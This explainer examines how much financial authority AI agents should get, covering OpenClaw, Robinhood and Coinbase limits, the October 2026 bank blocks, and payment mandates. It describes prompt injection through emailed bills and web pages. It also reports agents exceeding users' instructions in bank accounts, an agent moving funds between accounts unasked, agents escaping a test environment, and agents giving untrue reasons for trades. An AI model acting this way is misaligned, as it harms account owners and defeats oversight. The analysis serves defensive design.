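# How much financial freedom to give AI agents: from read-only assistants to agents that trade unsupervised

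## What it means to give an AI agent money

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment service. It can pay an electricity bill on the utility's website, whereas a chatbot without these tools can only explain the bill. People now connect agents to bank accounts, cards, brokerage accounts and cryptocurrency wallets, and must decide how much the agent may do without asking. Some let an agent only view a balance, while others give it a funded wallet and let it trade overnight.

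### How an agent pays a bill

Suppose a $140 electricity bill arrives by email at two in the morning, while the recipient is asleep. She has told her AI agent to keep up with the household bills. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people install on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp. OpenClaw is a good example because its developers document it in detail and because Meta modelled its own consumer agent, Muse, on it (Khaleej Times, *Meta launches AI agent 'Muse' that can access other apps*, 2026).

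A timer starts the agent's work. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a job called "Proactive check", which the setup process creates once and which normally runs every 30 minutes until the owner edits or deletes it. The owner's computer has to stay on for this, but some products don't require that. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes scheduled runs on Anthropic's servers, which continue after the user closes the laptop. One set of default instructions for OpenClaw has the agent check email regularly and tells it not to message the owner between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, though it can still work during those hours.

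The language model chooses each step. OpenClaw lets the owner pick the model, for instance ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, an analysis by the security company Trend Micro. A model on its own only produces text, so to act it writes a request in a fixed format. The surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next step. The things a model can request are its tools. In OpenClaw, these include a browser, commands on the computer, changes to files, and add-ons known as skills. Here the model requests new email, receives the bill, and looks for guidance on what to do with it.

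OpenClaw keeps this guidance in text files on disk, because the model carries nothing over between sessions except what the program has saved. The files hold the owner's preferences, lasting facts and decisions, and dated daily notes. In one of them, the model finds a note the owner dictated in the spring that it should pay utility bills from the joint account but ask first if a bill is above $200. The bill is for $140, so the model goes ahead without asking.

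To log in, the agent needs stored credentials, meaning passwords, login tokens or card numbers. OpenClaw keeps these on the owner's disk together with transcripts of past sessions, an arrangement Business Today (2026) called a single point of failure. Muse's system, by contrast, uses passwords and card details without showing them to the model, and the payment service Link creates a one-time card for each purchase, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Launches Muse, A Personal AI Agent That Can Handle Tasks* (2026). Once the utility's website confirms the payment, the agent records it in the day's note. If it doesn't, it may find the same email at the next check half an hour later and pay again.

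All of this has to pass through the model's context window, a working memory of fixed size measured in tokens, or pieces of words. When a long conversation nears the limit, the program replaces the older part with a summary. This process, called context compaction, can drop instructions or facts. OpenClaw's *Compaction* says that with a window of a million tokens, compaction starts at 750,000, and the summarising model receives at most about 40,000 tokens of the older history, or roughly a twentieth. The newest messages fill half of that allowance. The owner's own older messages get a quarter, and the program may trim each to 2,000 characters. If the summary fails its quality checks, the program uses the best one it has. In that case, pending requests can disappear from the model's context, although the full transcript stays on disk.

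OpenClaw tries to limit the damage by prompting the agent to save important facts to its notes before each compaction. This helps with forgetting, but it doesn't prevent disobedience, because a note is only more text for the model to read. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states, "Memory can preserve approval context, but it does not enforce policy." The instruction to ask before spending more than $200 only reminds the model, whereas a card with a $200 limit declines a $300 charge whatever the model has read or forgotten.

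The email itself is another weak point. Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or message that an agent wrongly treats as instructions. An emailed bill could include a sentence telling the agent to send the saved card details to another address, perhaps in type too small for the owner to notice. This differs from ordinary invoice fraud, such as a forged bill with a false account number, which might fool a person too. TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* says OpenClaw's team cannot fully eliminate the problem, because reading email and websites is the agent's normal work. Trend Micro says the same about every agent that relies on a language model for its reasoning.

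### Five levels of authority

Authority is what an agent is permitted to do. For money, it helps to sort the possibilities into five levels.

1. Read-only access. JPMorgan Chase lets customers share data such as balances with outside software through connecting services such as Plaid, but an outside agent cannot move money or pay bills that way, as The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) sets out.
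2. Propose and wait for approval. Muse can plan and shop in the background, and it returns to the owner for a yes before it buys.
3. Spend inside a capped account. At the US broker Robinhood, an agent trades from a dedicated account and can reach only the money in it. A customer who switches off approval of individual trades has an agent at this level.
4. Use the owner's real accounts freely. Some OpenClaw users handed over their credit card details so that the agent could make purchases, as TechSpot's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* reported. If an agent logs in to a bank with the owner's password, the bank's systems cannot tell the two apart.
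5. Hold and trade funds unsupervised. The agent controls a cryptocurrency wallet, including the secret key that authorises transfers, and trades from it for days or months. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of security research, define an "autonomous financial agent" in these terms: it keeps its own assets or payment credentials, plans and executes transactions, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and needs no human approval for each transaction.

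### Authority is not autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does without a person deciding on or approving the action, and it can vary while the agent's authority stays fixed. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that developers choose an agent's autonomy and need not let it rise with the model's capability. The essay separates autonomy from "agency", the capacity to act, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

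The same distinction applies to money. An agent that checks a balance every half hour for a year has plenty of autonomy but almost no authority. An agent that may wire any sum from any account, but only after the owner confirms each transfer, has plenty of authority but almost no autonomy. The five levels above are convenient, but they mix these two kinds of limit. Read-only access and capped accounts restrict authority, while approval restricts autonomy, and an owner can use both at once. Robinhood's in-app agents start with both limits, using a separate account and needing approval for every trade.

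The essay grades autonomy by the role left to the user.

- An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. The owner compares savings accounts herself and asks for a summary of the terms.
- A collaborator shares the work, and can edit the agent's plan or take over a step at any time.
- A consultant leaves planning and execution to the agent, which comes back for preferences: pay down the card first, or build up savings?
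- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature on something consequential.
- An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

The essay concedes that the risks of the observer arrangement may outweigh the benefits in most cases. It allows exceptions for closed test environments and for tasks so complex that human intervention makes the result worse. Few consumer products make their owner an observer by this strict definition, since a Robinhood customer who turns off approvals, for example, can turn them back on later.

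*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) offers a shorter scale for financial institutions: assist, recommend, act with approval, act autonomously. In trading, an agent that assists retrieves market data, and one that recommends proposes trades. An agent that acts with approval submits orders a person has accepted, and an autonomous one executes trades and adapts by itself. Han worries about keeping evidence of why a decision was made. If an agent only summarises a loan applicant's file, a human reviewer still makes the decision and can account for it. If the agent refuses the loan, the bank must be able to show later why it did so, which may be impossible once the provider has updated the model. In one of Han's experiments, a routine refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold, and the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal.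 On a smaller scale, a private owner who asks her agent why it sold a stock last Tuesday may get a plausible answer that isn't the actual reason.

Mao and colleagues use another scale, from Level 0, where the agent advises and humans act, to Level 3, where humans set only goals and constraints. Between these, a supervised agent handles pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits, and a delegated one acts more broadly under periodic review. The scale has no natural place for an agent that asks before every payment. The survey calls such tools "co-pilot systems" and excludes them from its definition of an autonomous financial agent.

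### The same model at different levels

Trend Micro's comparison of OpenClaw with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent shows how much permissions matter. The two scored about the same in most of Trend Micro's capability categories, and OpenClaw can also run on an OpenAI model. But ChatGPT Agent typically asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences and blocks bank transfers, while OpenClaw does not require the agent to ask about anything once the owner has granted permission.

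One error makes the difference concrete. Suppose the model misplaces a decimal point and reads the $140 bill as $1,400.

| Authority | Nearest step in Han's scale | Result of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Assist | The owner gets a wrong reminder and no money moves |
| Propose and wait | Act with approval | The owner sees a request for $1,400 and can reject it, if she reads it |
| Capped account holding $300 | Act autonomously | The payment fails for lack of funds |
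| Owner's real accounts | Act autonomously | $1,400 leaves her current account and she must ask the utility to return the excess |
| Agent's own crypto wallet | Act autonomously | $1,400 goes to the recipient, who alone can send it back |

Three rows of the table share the same step of Han's scale, but their immediate losses range from nothing to $1,260 that may be unrecoverable. The difference comes from how much money the agent can reach and how the payment is sent, which a scale of autonomy does not measure. The table also makes the cautious rows look slightly safer than they are. A $300 cap does not stop a forged bill for $140, and a read-only agent can still leak balances and transactions to a fraudster who hijacks it by prompt injection.

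### Two people with $5,000

How much this matters depends on whose money it is. Suppose Ruth and Owen each put $5,000 into an account for a trading agent. Ruth has another $80,000 in savings, but Owen needs his $5,000 for the next two months' rent.

Risk tolerance is how much chance of loss a person will accept for a given chance of gain. Suppose an agent offers two people a strategy for investing $5,000 each, with even odds of gaining 40% or losing 30%. The average result is a gain of $250. If both accept, their risk tolerance is the same, at least for this bet.

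Risk capacity is how much a person can lose before important needs go unmet, however willing they are to take risks. If the bet goes badly, each account falls to $3,500. Ruth loses less than 2% of her savings, while Owen can pay the first month but is $1,500 short for the second. He has no capacity for loss over those two months, and neither his cheerful answer nor the $5,000 cap on the account changes that. The opposite mismatch is also possible, since a wealthy person who can easily afford to lose $50 may hate losing it.

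Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, and how much money and time that takes. A cardholder can often dispute a charge. The owner of a badly chosen share can sell it, but only at the current price. The sender of a crypto transfer usually can't get it back. A refund that arrives after six weeks fully repays Ruth, but it comes too late for Owen if his rent was due in the second week.

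### From crypto experiments to mass-market agents

- 2024: Crypto developers experiment with giving language models wallets. In July the investor Marc Andreessen sends $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot run by Andy Ayrey.
- 2025: Visa introduces a platform for delegating online shopping to agents, a launch that CNA's *Robinhood opens platform to AI agents for trading, credit card purchases* recalls. Late in the year Peter Steinberger releases the program that becomes OpenClaw.
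- Early 2026: OpenClaw spreads rapidly, after earlier names including Clawdbot and Moltbot. In March developers propose ERC-8183, a standard for commercial transactions between agents on the Ethereum blockchain.
- 27 May 2026: Robinhood (2026) opens trading and credit card purchases to customers' own agents.
- 8 September 2026: Meta (2026) launches Muse, at first only in the United States.
- 29 September 2026: Robinhood (2026) announces agents inside its own app. More than 150,000 customers have opened agent trading accounts since May.
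- 13 to 20 October 2026: JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup make public that they block outside agents from logging in to customer accounts. In the same period Wells Fargo moves to allow agents at the customer's own risk, under terms that take effect on 24 November.

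## The case for read-only access or approval of every payment

Some people think an outside agent, meaning one that a customer brings to a bank or broker from another company, should be allowed to look at accounts but never move money. Others would also let it prepare payments, as long as a person approves each one before the money leaves. In October 2026 several of the largest US financial firms adopted policies along these lines.

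### What the banks did in October 2026

On 13 October an analyst asked JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, about the risk that agents pose to banks. Dimon replied that there could be thousands of "rogue agents" (ABC Money, *Dimon says JPMorgan will not let outside AI agents into customer accounts*, 2026). A rogue agent is generally an AI system that pursues its goal by acting outside the limits its user or developer intended (Pan, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*, 2026). JPMorgan uses agents internally, so Dimon was not rejecting them altogether. In a speech in Chicago he objected that an agent needs the customer's bank code to make payments, and that the customer then has to assume it will behave properly.

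Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, told CNBC on 14 October that the bank was working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises any money leaving an account (International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*). The bank also wants customers to be able to trace money that an agent has moved (The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, 2026). Rick Wurster of the broker Charles Schwab told Bloomberg that neither Schwab nor the client can control an outside agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong (Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money*).

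On 22 October the news site Axios reported that banks had found agents operating inside customer accounts. Many of these customers had handed over their login details. Some agents had contacted bank call centres, and some seemed to go beyond their users' instructions. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* gives a hypothetical example of how this could happen without malice. A user asks an agent to buy something with a card that has no credit left, so the agent logs in to the user's bank and moves money from another account to complete the purchase.

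| Firm | Policy on outside agents | Who confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks logins with a customer's credentials; allows read-only access through approved services | Chief executive and a spokeswoman |
| Bank of America | Limits access to deposits; wants a human to approve outgoing money | Chief executive |
| Citi | Bars agents from logging in or making transactions; allows limited read-only access | The bank, in a statement |
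| Charles Schwab | Blocks logins; plans a read-only connection | Chief executive |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Unnamed sources |

The evidence that banks blocked agents is much firmer than the evidence that agents exceeded their instructions. Two unnamed people confirmed the blocking to Reuters. The claim that agents exceeded their instructions came from Axios, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*, and Axios relied on unnamed people at the banks. Axios did not say how many accounts were involved and identified no confirmed losses. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". An Axios reporter later told CBS News that some agents appeared to have entered accounts without permission, according to The Blaze (2026), but that is not a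 documented case either.

The problem also appears small so far at Schwab. Wurster said the firm, which holds $13.3 trillion of client assets, was blocking major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week. He thought the number was low because few people use agents this way, Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps* reported. The banks' policy, and the case for it, therefore rest more on what agents might do than on a record of harm.

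### The argument for read-only access

The argument has four premises.

1. Banks cannot reliably tell an agent that is following its customer's wishes from one that isn't.
2. A customer who shares a password lets the agent do everything the customer can do.
3. Money that has left an account is hard to recover.
4. Most of the benefit of an agent comes from reading accounts, not from moving money.

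If all four are true, permission to pay adds a small benefit and a risk of losing the whole balance. Suppose the permission saves a customer $100 a year compared with a read-only agent, and the account holds $20,000. The customer loses money on average if the permission adds more than a 1 in 200 chance each year of losing the $20,000. Nobody has measured the real chance. For someone who needs the money for rent, even a much smaller chance could be too high.

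The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, gave the most specific account of how such a loss could happen. In a November blog post quoted in FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*, it warned that a successful prompt injection could let a fraudster empty an account. It said that developers train models to resist these attacks, but that the models are "not nearly good enough". A read-only connection is attractive because it prevents this particular loss even if the injection succeeds.

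Schwab's planned connection shows how this would work. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model request data and actions from an outside service. A customer's chosen model could ask Schwab for a balance or for investment research. Schwab would not let the connection start a transfer, so even a hijacked agent could not use it to move money. This protection depends on the permissions Schwab sets, since another firm could use MCP to let agents trade. Schwab has also introduced its own assistant, Charley, which answers questions and does some administrative tasks.

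A read-only connection can still leak a client's data. Mike Wilson, the chief executive of Hamachi.ai, warned in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that the data "could go anywhere". A fraudster who knows a customer's balance, employer and usual payments can write a more convincing scam, but still has to fool somebody into sending the money.

### Can banks recognise a rogue agent?

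A senior bank official told Axios that banks struggle to tell agents apart and to know whether a customer has authorised the agent they detect (Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026)). A survey by the fraud-prevention company Darwinium found that 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% of organisations across industries (American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*). Darwinium sells tools for this problem, so it has an interest in the result.

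On the other hand, a banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents that use customers' credentials, as Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reported. The two claims are compatible because a bank may notice that software is operating an account, perhaps from how it moves through the website, without knowing what the customer told it to do. The banks' counts of blocked logins also leave out any agents they failed to notice.

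Better identification would solve part of this problem. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer, according to The National Law Review. The bank would then know it was dealing with, say, Ruth's agent, but not whether Ruth wanted to send $900 to a roofer. Only Ruth knows that, so the difficulty of recognising a rogue agent is a better reason to ask for her approval than to forbid the payment.

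### Does access have to mean a password?

The premise about passwords is correct. An agent that logs in as the customer has all of the customer's permissions, and the bank has no separate record of what the agent did. The National Law Review notes that this kind of access also defeats multi-factor authentication, the extra check meant to establish that the customer is present. A password gives an agent far more access than it needs to summarize last month's spending.

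But this objection applies to passwords, and there are other ways to give an agent access. Theo Wasserberg, an executive at the financial software company Embat, told ABC Money that businesses have long used mandates to let other people act on their accounts. A mandate might let a bookkeeper pay suppliers up to a limit and require a second signature above it, with a record of who authorised what. Wasserberg argues that an agent should have a digital mandate that sets what it can see, what it can do and when a human must sign off. A bank could, for example, let an agent pay an existing electricity supplier but not add a new recipient.

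A JPMorgan spokeswoman told CNBC that it is unsafe for third parties to obtain customers' credentials and log in on their behalf, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. This is a good reason to block password logins, but it doesn't explain why JPMorgan's approved connections, which don't give the agent a password, should exclude paying a bill.

### Which payments are hard to recover?

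Danny Lohrfink, a cofounder of Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside that a wire transfer has no "undo button", and that AI should inform financial decisions but not execute them fully unsupervised. He is right about wires, but card charges are easier to reverse, and if an agent moves $500 from a customer's current account to her savings at the same bank, she can usually move it back within minutes.

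The premise therefore supports a stricter rule for wires and new recipients than for transfers between a customer's own accounts. But even easily reversed transfers can do harm. If the agent moves Owen's rent money into savings the night before his landlord collects it, the payment may fail and he may owe a fee. How easily a customer can recover money also depends on who is liable for an agent's mistake, and the banks' new terms put much of that liability on customers.

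### How much of the benefit comes from reading?

An agent that can only read accounts can find forgotten subscriptions, notice that a shop has charged twice and warn that the balance won't cover next week's bills. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have worked with similar permissions for years. Many consumers also seem content with this level of access. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites a survey in which 50% of Americans had made a retail purchase with the help of AI, but only 24% were willing to let an agent shop and pay. These figures don't show how much people would gain by giving agents more freedom.

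Idle cash is the best counterexample. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while some online accounts pay between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the difference is roughly $320 to $490 a year. A read-only agent can point this out, but the owner gets the extra interest only if someone moves the money.

Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called fears of an AI-driven exodus of deposits "completely overdone" because customers can already move their money online quickly themselves (Pan). Yet JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. People and businesses need some of this money at hand, but some of it probably stays there because moving it is a chore. For those customers, another reminder may achieve little, and most of the benefit would come from an agent that moves the money for them. This is the weakest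 of the four premises.

### Asking before each payment

An owner who approves each payment still gets much of that benefit. The agent can find the better account, fill in the form and ask the owner to confirm a transfer of $8,000. The owner approves once and earns interest for years. An agent that receives an electricity bill at two in the morning can prepare the payment and wait until breakfast for approval, since such bills are rarely due within hours.

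Requiring approval for every payment has greater drawbacks when payments are frequent or urgent. An agent that moves spare cash every few days would have to interrupt its owner each time. An agent watching for a scarce concert ticket may lose it while its owner is in a meeting. Eric Hal Schwartz accepts these drawbacks in TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*. He opposes a complete ban and dislikes banks choosing which services their customers may use, but he would want an agent to ask every time, so that it could not treat a remark from last Tuesday as permission for a transfer today.

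A payment request is also safer when it comes from the bank's own app than when it comes from the agent, provided the agent cannot operate that app. The bank can show the real recipient and amount, and refuse to send the money until the owner responds. If the agent has the owner's password and the only safeguard is an instruction to check with her first, it can lose or misinterpret that instruction and confirm the payment itself. Moynihan's demand that a human authorise outgoing money makes most sense when the bank makes the request. This protection still depends on the owner reading the request, and there is evidence that people often approve without reading.

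### The argument against fully autonomous agents

The banks' concerns resemble a broader argument about AI in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), a paper by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers rank systems by how much control people give up, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs its own code without human constraints. After considering how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy, they conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which a person keeps some control.

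One example is a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People checked other warning systems and found that there was no attack. A second, independent check can catch an error that the first system can't detect. In the same way, an owner who knows she hasn't hired a roofer can catch a payment to one.

In July 2026, as Pan recounts, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems. Those agents were not managing anyone's savings, but the incident shows that agents can get past restrictions their own developer designed.

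Even so, the argument doesn't settle how much freedom a payment agent should have. An agent that can only pay three named utilities is far from the unconstrained system that Mitchell and her colleagues want nobody to build. They claim that risk rises with autonomy, but that doesn't establish how quickly it rises or whether the benefits rise faster. The Knight Institute's essay on levels of autonomy is less absolute, since it allows exceptions even for agents that run with almost no human control. Limiting an agent's access to money also caps the cost of its worst mistake, however autonomous it is.

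### Sacks's reply to the banks

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, replied to the Axios story within days. The Blaze quotes him as saying that most of the activity in the story seemed to be customers sharing their credentials so that agents could act for them. He acknowledged that this might break the banks' terms, but said it was in no way a cyberattack. Sacks wants banks to support "user-directed agents" and gives the example of American Express, which has an authorised connection with Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access.

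Sacks and the banks both accept limits for now and disagree mainly about how soon banks should build something better. Sacks called read-only access a "sensible interim step" and said that full access with a user's credentials needs a careful approach. The Bank Policy Institute says that agents should not have access to accounts yet. Sacks is right that a customer who shares a password is not the victim of a break-in, but a fraudster can still use prompt injection to hijack an agent that the customer willingly let in.

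### Are the banks protecting customers or deposits?

Critics also suspect the banks' motives. Paying 3% on the $1.6 trillion of interest-free deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings, according to The Paypers. Lohrfink, who opposes unsupervised transfers himself, says friction keeps cash in accounts where banks can lend it out at higher rates. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own service for moving spare cash, called Smart Cash.

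Financial firms that restrict third-party access have been accused of anticompetitive conduct before. In late 2025 Fidelity and Schwab, citing security, required some customers to reset logins they had shared with software that their financial advisers used to view workplace retirement accounts. Yoav Zurel, the chief executive of Pontera, which makes such software, called Fidelity's action an "anticompetitive power grab" that pushed customers towards Fidelity's own advisers (The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*). JPMorgan's 2025 dispute with Plaid ended in an agreement on paid access to data, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents*.

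A bank can profit from a rule that also protects its customers, so a financial motive doesn't make the security argument wrong. Some evidence also contradicts the simplest version of the accusation. Wells Fargo has a lot of cheap deposits to lose, but it chose to allow agents at the customer's own risk. In September, Bank of America and five other banks published principles for agents that shop and pay, which would be an odd step for a bank that wanted to keep agents away from money altogether.

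Some people also argue that the friction benefits the public. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned of an "agentic bank run", in which software moves so much cash in search of higher rates that banks lose the low-interest deposits they use to fund loans. That could hurt borrowers and perhaps make banks less stable. But this is a reason to limit agents that work well, and a customer earning 0.1% on her savings might fairly object if her bank presented the limits as protection against rogue agents.

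The banks' motives will be easier to judge once safer connections exist. Suppose a customer's outside agent prepares a transfer to a rival bank, and she approves it in her own bank's app. Her bank then has her consent without having to accept a shared password. If it still refuses the transfer but lets its own assistant move money between its own products, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

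### Blocked users may share passwords instead

Restrictions could also backfire. An agent with read-only access can't pay a customer's bills. If her bank offers no approved way for the agent to make payments, she may give it her password, which is the arrangement that worries banks most. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords* reported that the bank has asked customers not to do this, but the request doesn't give them another way to have an agent pay their bills.

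There is little evidence that this happens. Akoya, which has a commercial interest because it sells official data connections to banks, warned in *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) that banks without such connections may already have limited visibility of the agents their customers use. In the dispute over retirement accounts, one adviser said he could get around the block by sharing screens with clients. This suggests people do look for ways around restrictions, though screen sharing is safer than sharing a password because the client is present. None of the October reports compares password sharing before and after a bank introduced its block.

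In October 2024, US regulators tried to reduce password sharing by requiring banks to offer customers' authorised third parties a dedicated connection for account data. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court has since stopped enforcement. The April 2026 deadline for the largest banks passed without effect, and regulators are now reconsidering the rule, including whether banks may charge for access. JPMorgan has not said how or when it might let outside agents act directly on accounts.

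## The case for a separate account with limits

A compromise between the banks' position and full access is to let an agent pay and trade without asking, but only with money its owner can afford to lose. The owner might put $500 in a separate account and accept from the start that all of it could be lost. Robinhood built its agent products around this idea.

The main advantage of a separate account is that its limit holds when other safeguards fail. If the model stops following an instruction, or a fraudster hijacks it, the rest of the owner's money is still out of reach. The limit also raises the level of risk at which using the agent stops being worthwhile. If the agent can reach only $500 and still saves her $100 a year, she loses money on average only when the annual chance of losing everything in the account is above 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 200 for an account holding $20,000.

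But a cap often reduces the gains too. Moving $500 of idle cash to a better account earns only $16 to $25 a year, a twentieth of what $10,000 would earn. A separate account with limits suits small purchases and experiments better than managing someone's savings.

### How Robinhood limits an agent

A Robinhood customer who wants to trade with her own agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, first connects it through MCP, the standard Schwab plans to use for its read-only connection. She then opens a dedicated account, which starts empty, and moves money into it. The agent can place trades only in that account, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

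The agent works through a fixed set of tools. An early version of Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten: eight look up information or simulate an order, one places orders and one cancels them. None sends money out of Robinhood, so a fraudster who hijacked the agent couldn't make it wire him the balance. He could still make it buy bad shares, and might profit if they were obscure ones he already owned. Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency, but agents still can't transfer or lend crypto, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from some of the companies it features.

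*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Robinhood's in-app agents, which don't require an outside AI product, also let customers limit how much the agent trades at a time. By default, customers must approve each trade, but they can turn this setting off. Finder says the approval setting is still rolling out for outside agents. Customers who don't have it yet must rely on their instructions to the agent or on the settings of their AI app.

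Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade and shows the account's profit or loss in a live feed. The notification comes after the trade, so it can only help her prevent the next mistake. She can disconnect the agent with one tap, but she still owns whatever it bought. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an unreleased version, pausing the agent doesn't cancel orders Robinhood has already received. The terms for customers may differ.

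For shopping, the agent gets a virtual credit card with its own number. Fortune (2026) reported that the customer can set a monthly cap, delete the card at any time, and choose to approve each purchase. Suppose she tells the agent to buy a pair of trainers when the price falls below $300, and sets the card's limit at $350 to leave room for tax and delivery. If the agent misread the $300 condition and tried to buy a $900 pair, the card would decline the payment.

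### From technical users to 29 million customers

The May 2026 launch was a trial version for people willing to connect their own agents. It covered only shares, customers had to set it up on a desktop computer, and Robinhood emailed them when they got access, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

The in-app agents of late September were meant for Robinhood's other customers. Roberts reported that all of the company's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, but Robinhood said the agents were "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". On an earnings call on 27 October, the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said customers could now trade through agents in the app, though the features were still at an early stage. He also said that agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to the transcript from the Chinese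 financial news site 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

Finder, citing Robinhood, reports that about 200,000 customers have agent accounts and have traded more than $1.6 billion in total. Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers at the end of October, so about 0.7% of them had opened an agent account. If the figures for accounts and assets describe roughly the same date, the average account held about $1,250. The typical balance could be much smaller if a few large accounts raised the average. The $1.6 billion is also tiny compared with the $325 billion of shares that Robinhood's customers traded in October alone.

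Robinhood said in September that agents used its tools almost 30 million times a day. Checking a price counts as using a tool, although Roberts described the figure as agents "transacting" 30 million times a day. With 150,000 accounts open at the time, the average was about 200 uses per account per day, most of them probably look-ups.

These figures show that some customers will trust an agent with a modest sum, but not whether the agents made them any money. Robinhood can profit either way. Instead of charging commission on shares, it receives payments from the trading firms and exchanges it sends orders to, as The Information explained. Robinhood therefore earns more when agents trade more, and a cap on the account's balance doesn't limit how often the agent trades.

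### Coinbase's limits

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency exchange, offers wallets designed for agents. Developers can set spending limits, rate limits and usage controls on them, according to Erik Reppel, who heads engineering for Coinbase's developer platform (Mavrou, *AI Agents Can Trade Markets While You Sleep*). A rate limit restricts how often an agent can pay. If a developer allows $5 per payment and ten payments an hour, the agent can spend at most $50 an hour, or $1,200 a day.

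$500 is more exposed in a crypto wallet than in a Robinhood agent account, because an agent can send money from the wallet to a thief. Payment limits therefore matter more at Coinbase, and so does which program enforces them. Rodrigo Coelho, the chief executive of the blockchain company Edge & Node, told Mavrou that developers shouldn't rely on the agent's own application to count its spending. The bug that makes an agent overspend may also break the counter. A limit enforced by the wallet or the payment company avoids that problem.

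### Permission that a merchant or bank can check

A cap limits how much an agent spends but not what it buys, so the agent can still pay a forged bill that is under the cap. Payment protocols try to prevent this by recording the owner's permission in a form that a shop or bank can check for itself.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls these records mandates. Suppose Ruth wants running shoes for under $120 by Friday and won't be at her phone when they come into stock.

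1. Her agent writes down the conditions, and Ruth approves them on her phone.
2. The phone signs the text with a secret key, which produces an "intent mandate". Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that Ruth's phone signed exactly this text. If someone changes $120 to $1,200, the check fails.
3. The agent finds a pair for $110 and sends the order with the mandate.
4. The shop compares the two before it accepts the order.

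If Ruth is present when the agent finds the shoes, she signs a "cart mandate" instead, which lists the exact items and price. The bank and the card network receive a "payment mandate", which shows that an agent took part and whether Ruth was there.

This is better than a note in OpenClaw's memory, because a malicious web page that changes what the model does next can't change what Ruth signed. The page can still steer the agent towards a bad pair of shoes at $119, and a mandate for "something nice for my mother" gives the shop almost nothing to check. Somebody also has to refuse payments that don't match the mandate.

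Under Agent Pay, which Mastercard announced in April 2025, the company registers agents and issues "agentic tokens" that stand in for the card number and link a payment to a particular agent. Like Meta's Poppy protocol, this would help banks tell agents apart but wouldn't show whether Ruth wanted the shoes.

For crypto payments, Wang (2026), in *AESP*, proposes a stricter gate. Before an agent can pay, a separate program checks eight things:

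- the size of the payment
- the time
- the recipient
- the blockchain
- the type of action
- whether the owner has paid this recipient before
- the balance that would remain
- the total budget

A payment that fails any check goes to the owner's phone for a decision. To raise a spending limit, the owner must also confirm with a biometric check such as a fingerprint. When two agents make a deal, both sign the same terms, so neither can change them alone.

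All of this depends on keeping the agent away from the key that signs payments, and Wang says that direct access to the key voids the guarantee. The target is to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments automatically while stopping or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but this is still a hypothesis to test. For someone who makes 40 legitimate payments a month, 5% would mean two interruptions.

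### Which actions can an owner safely delegate?

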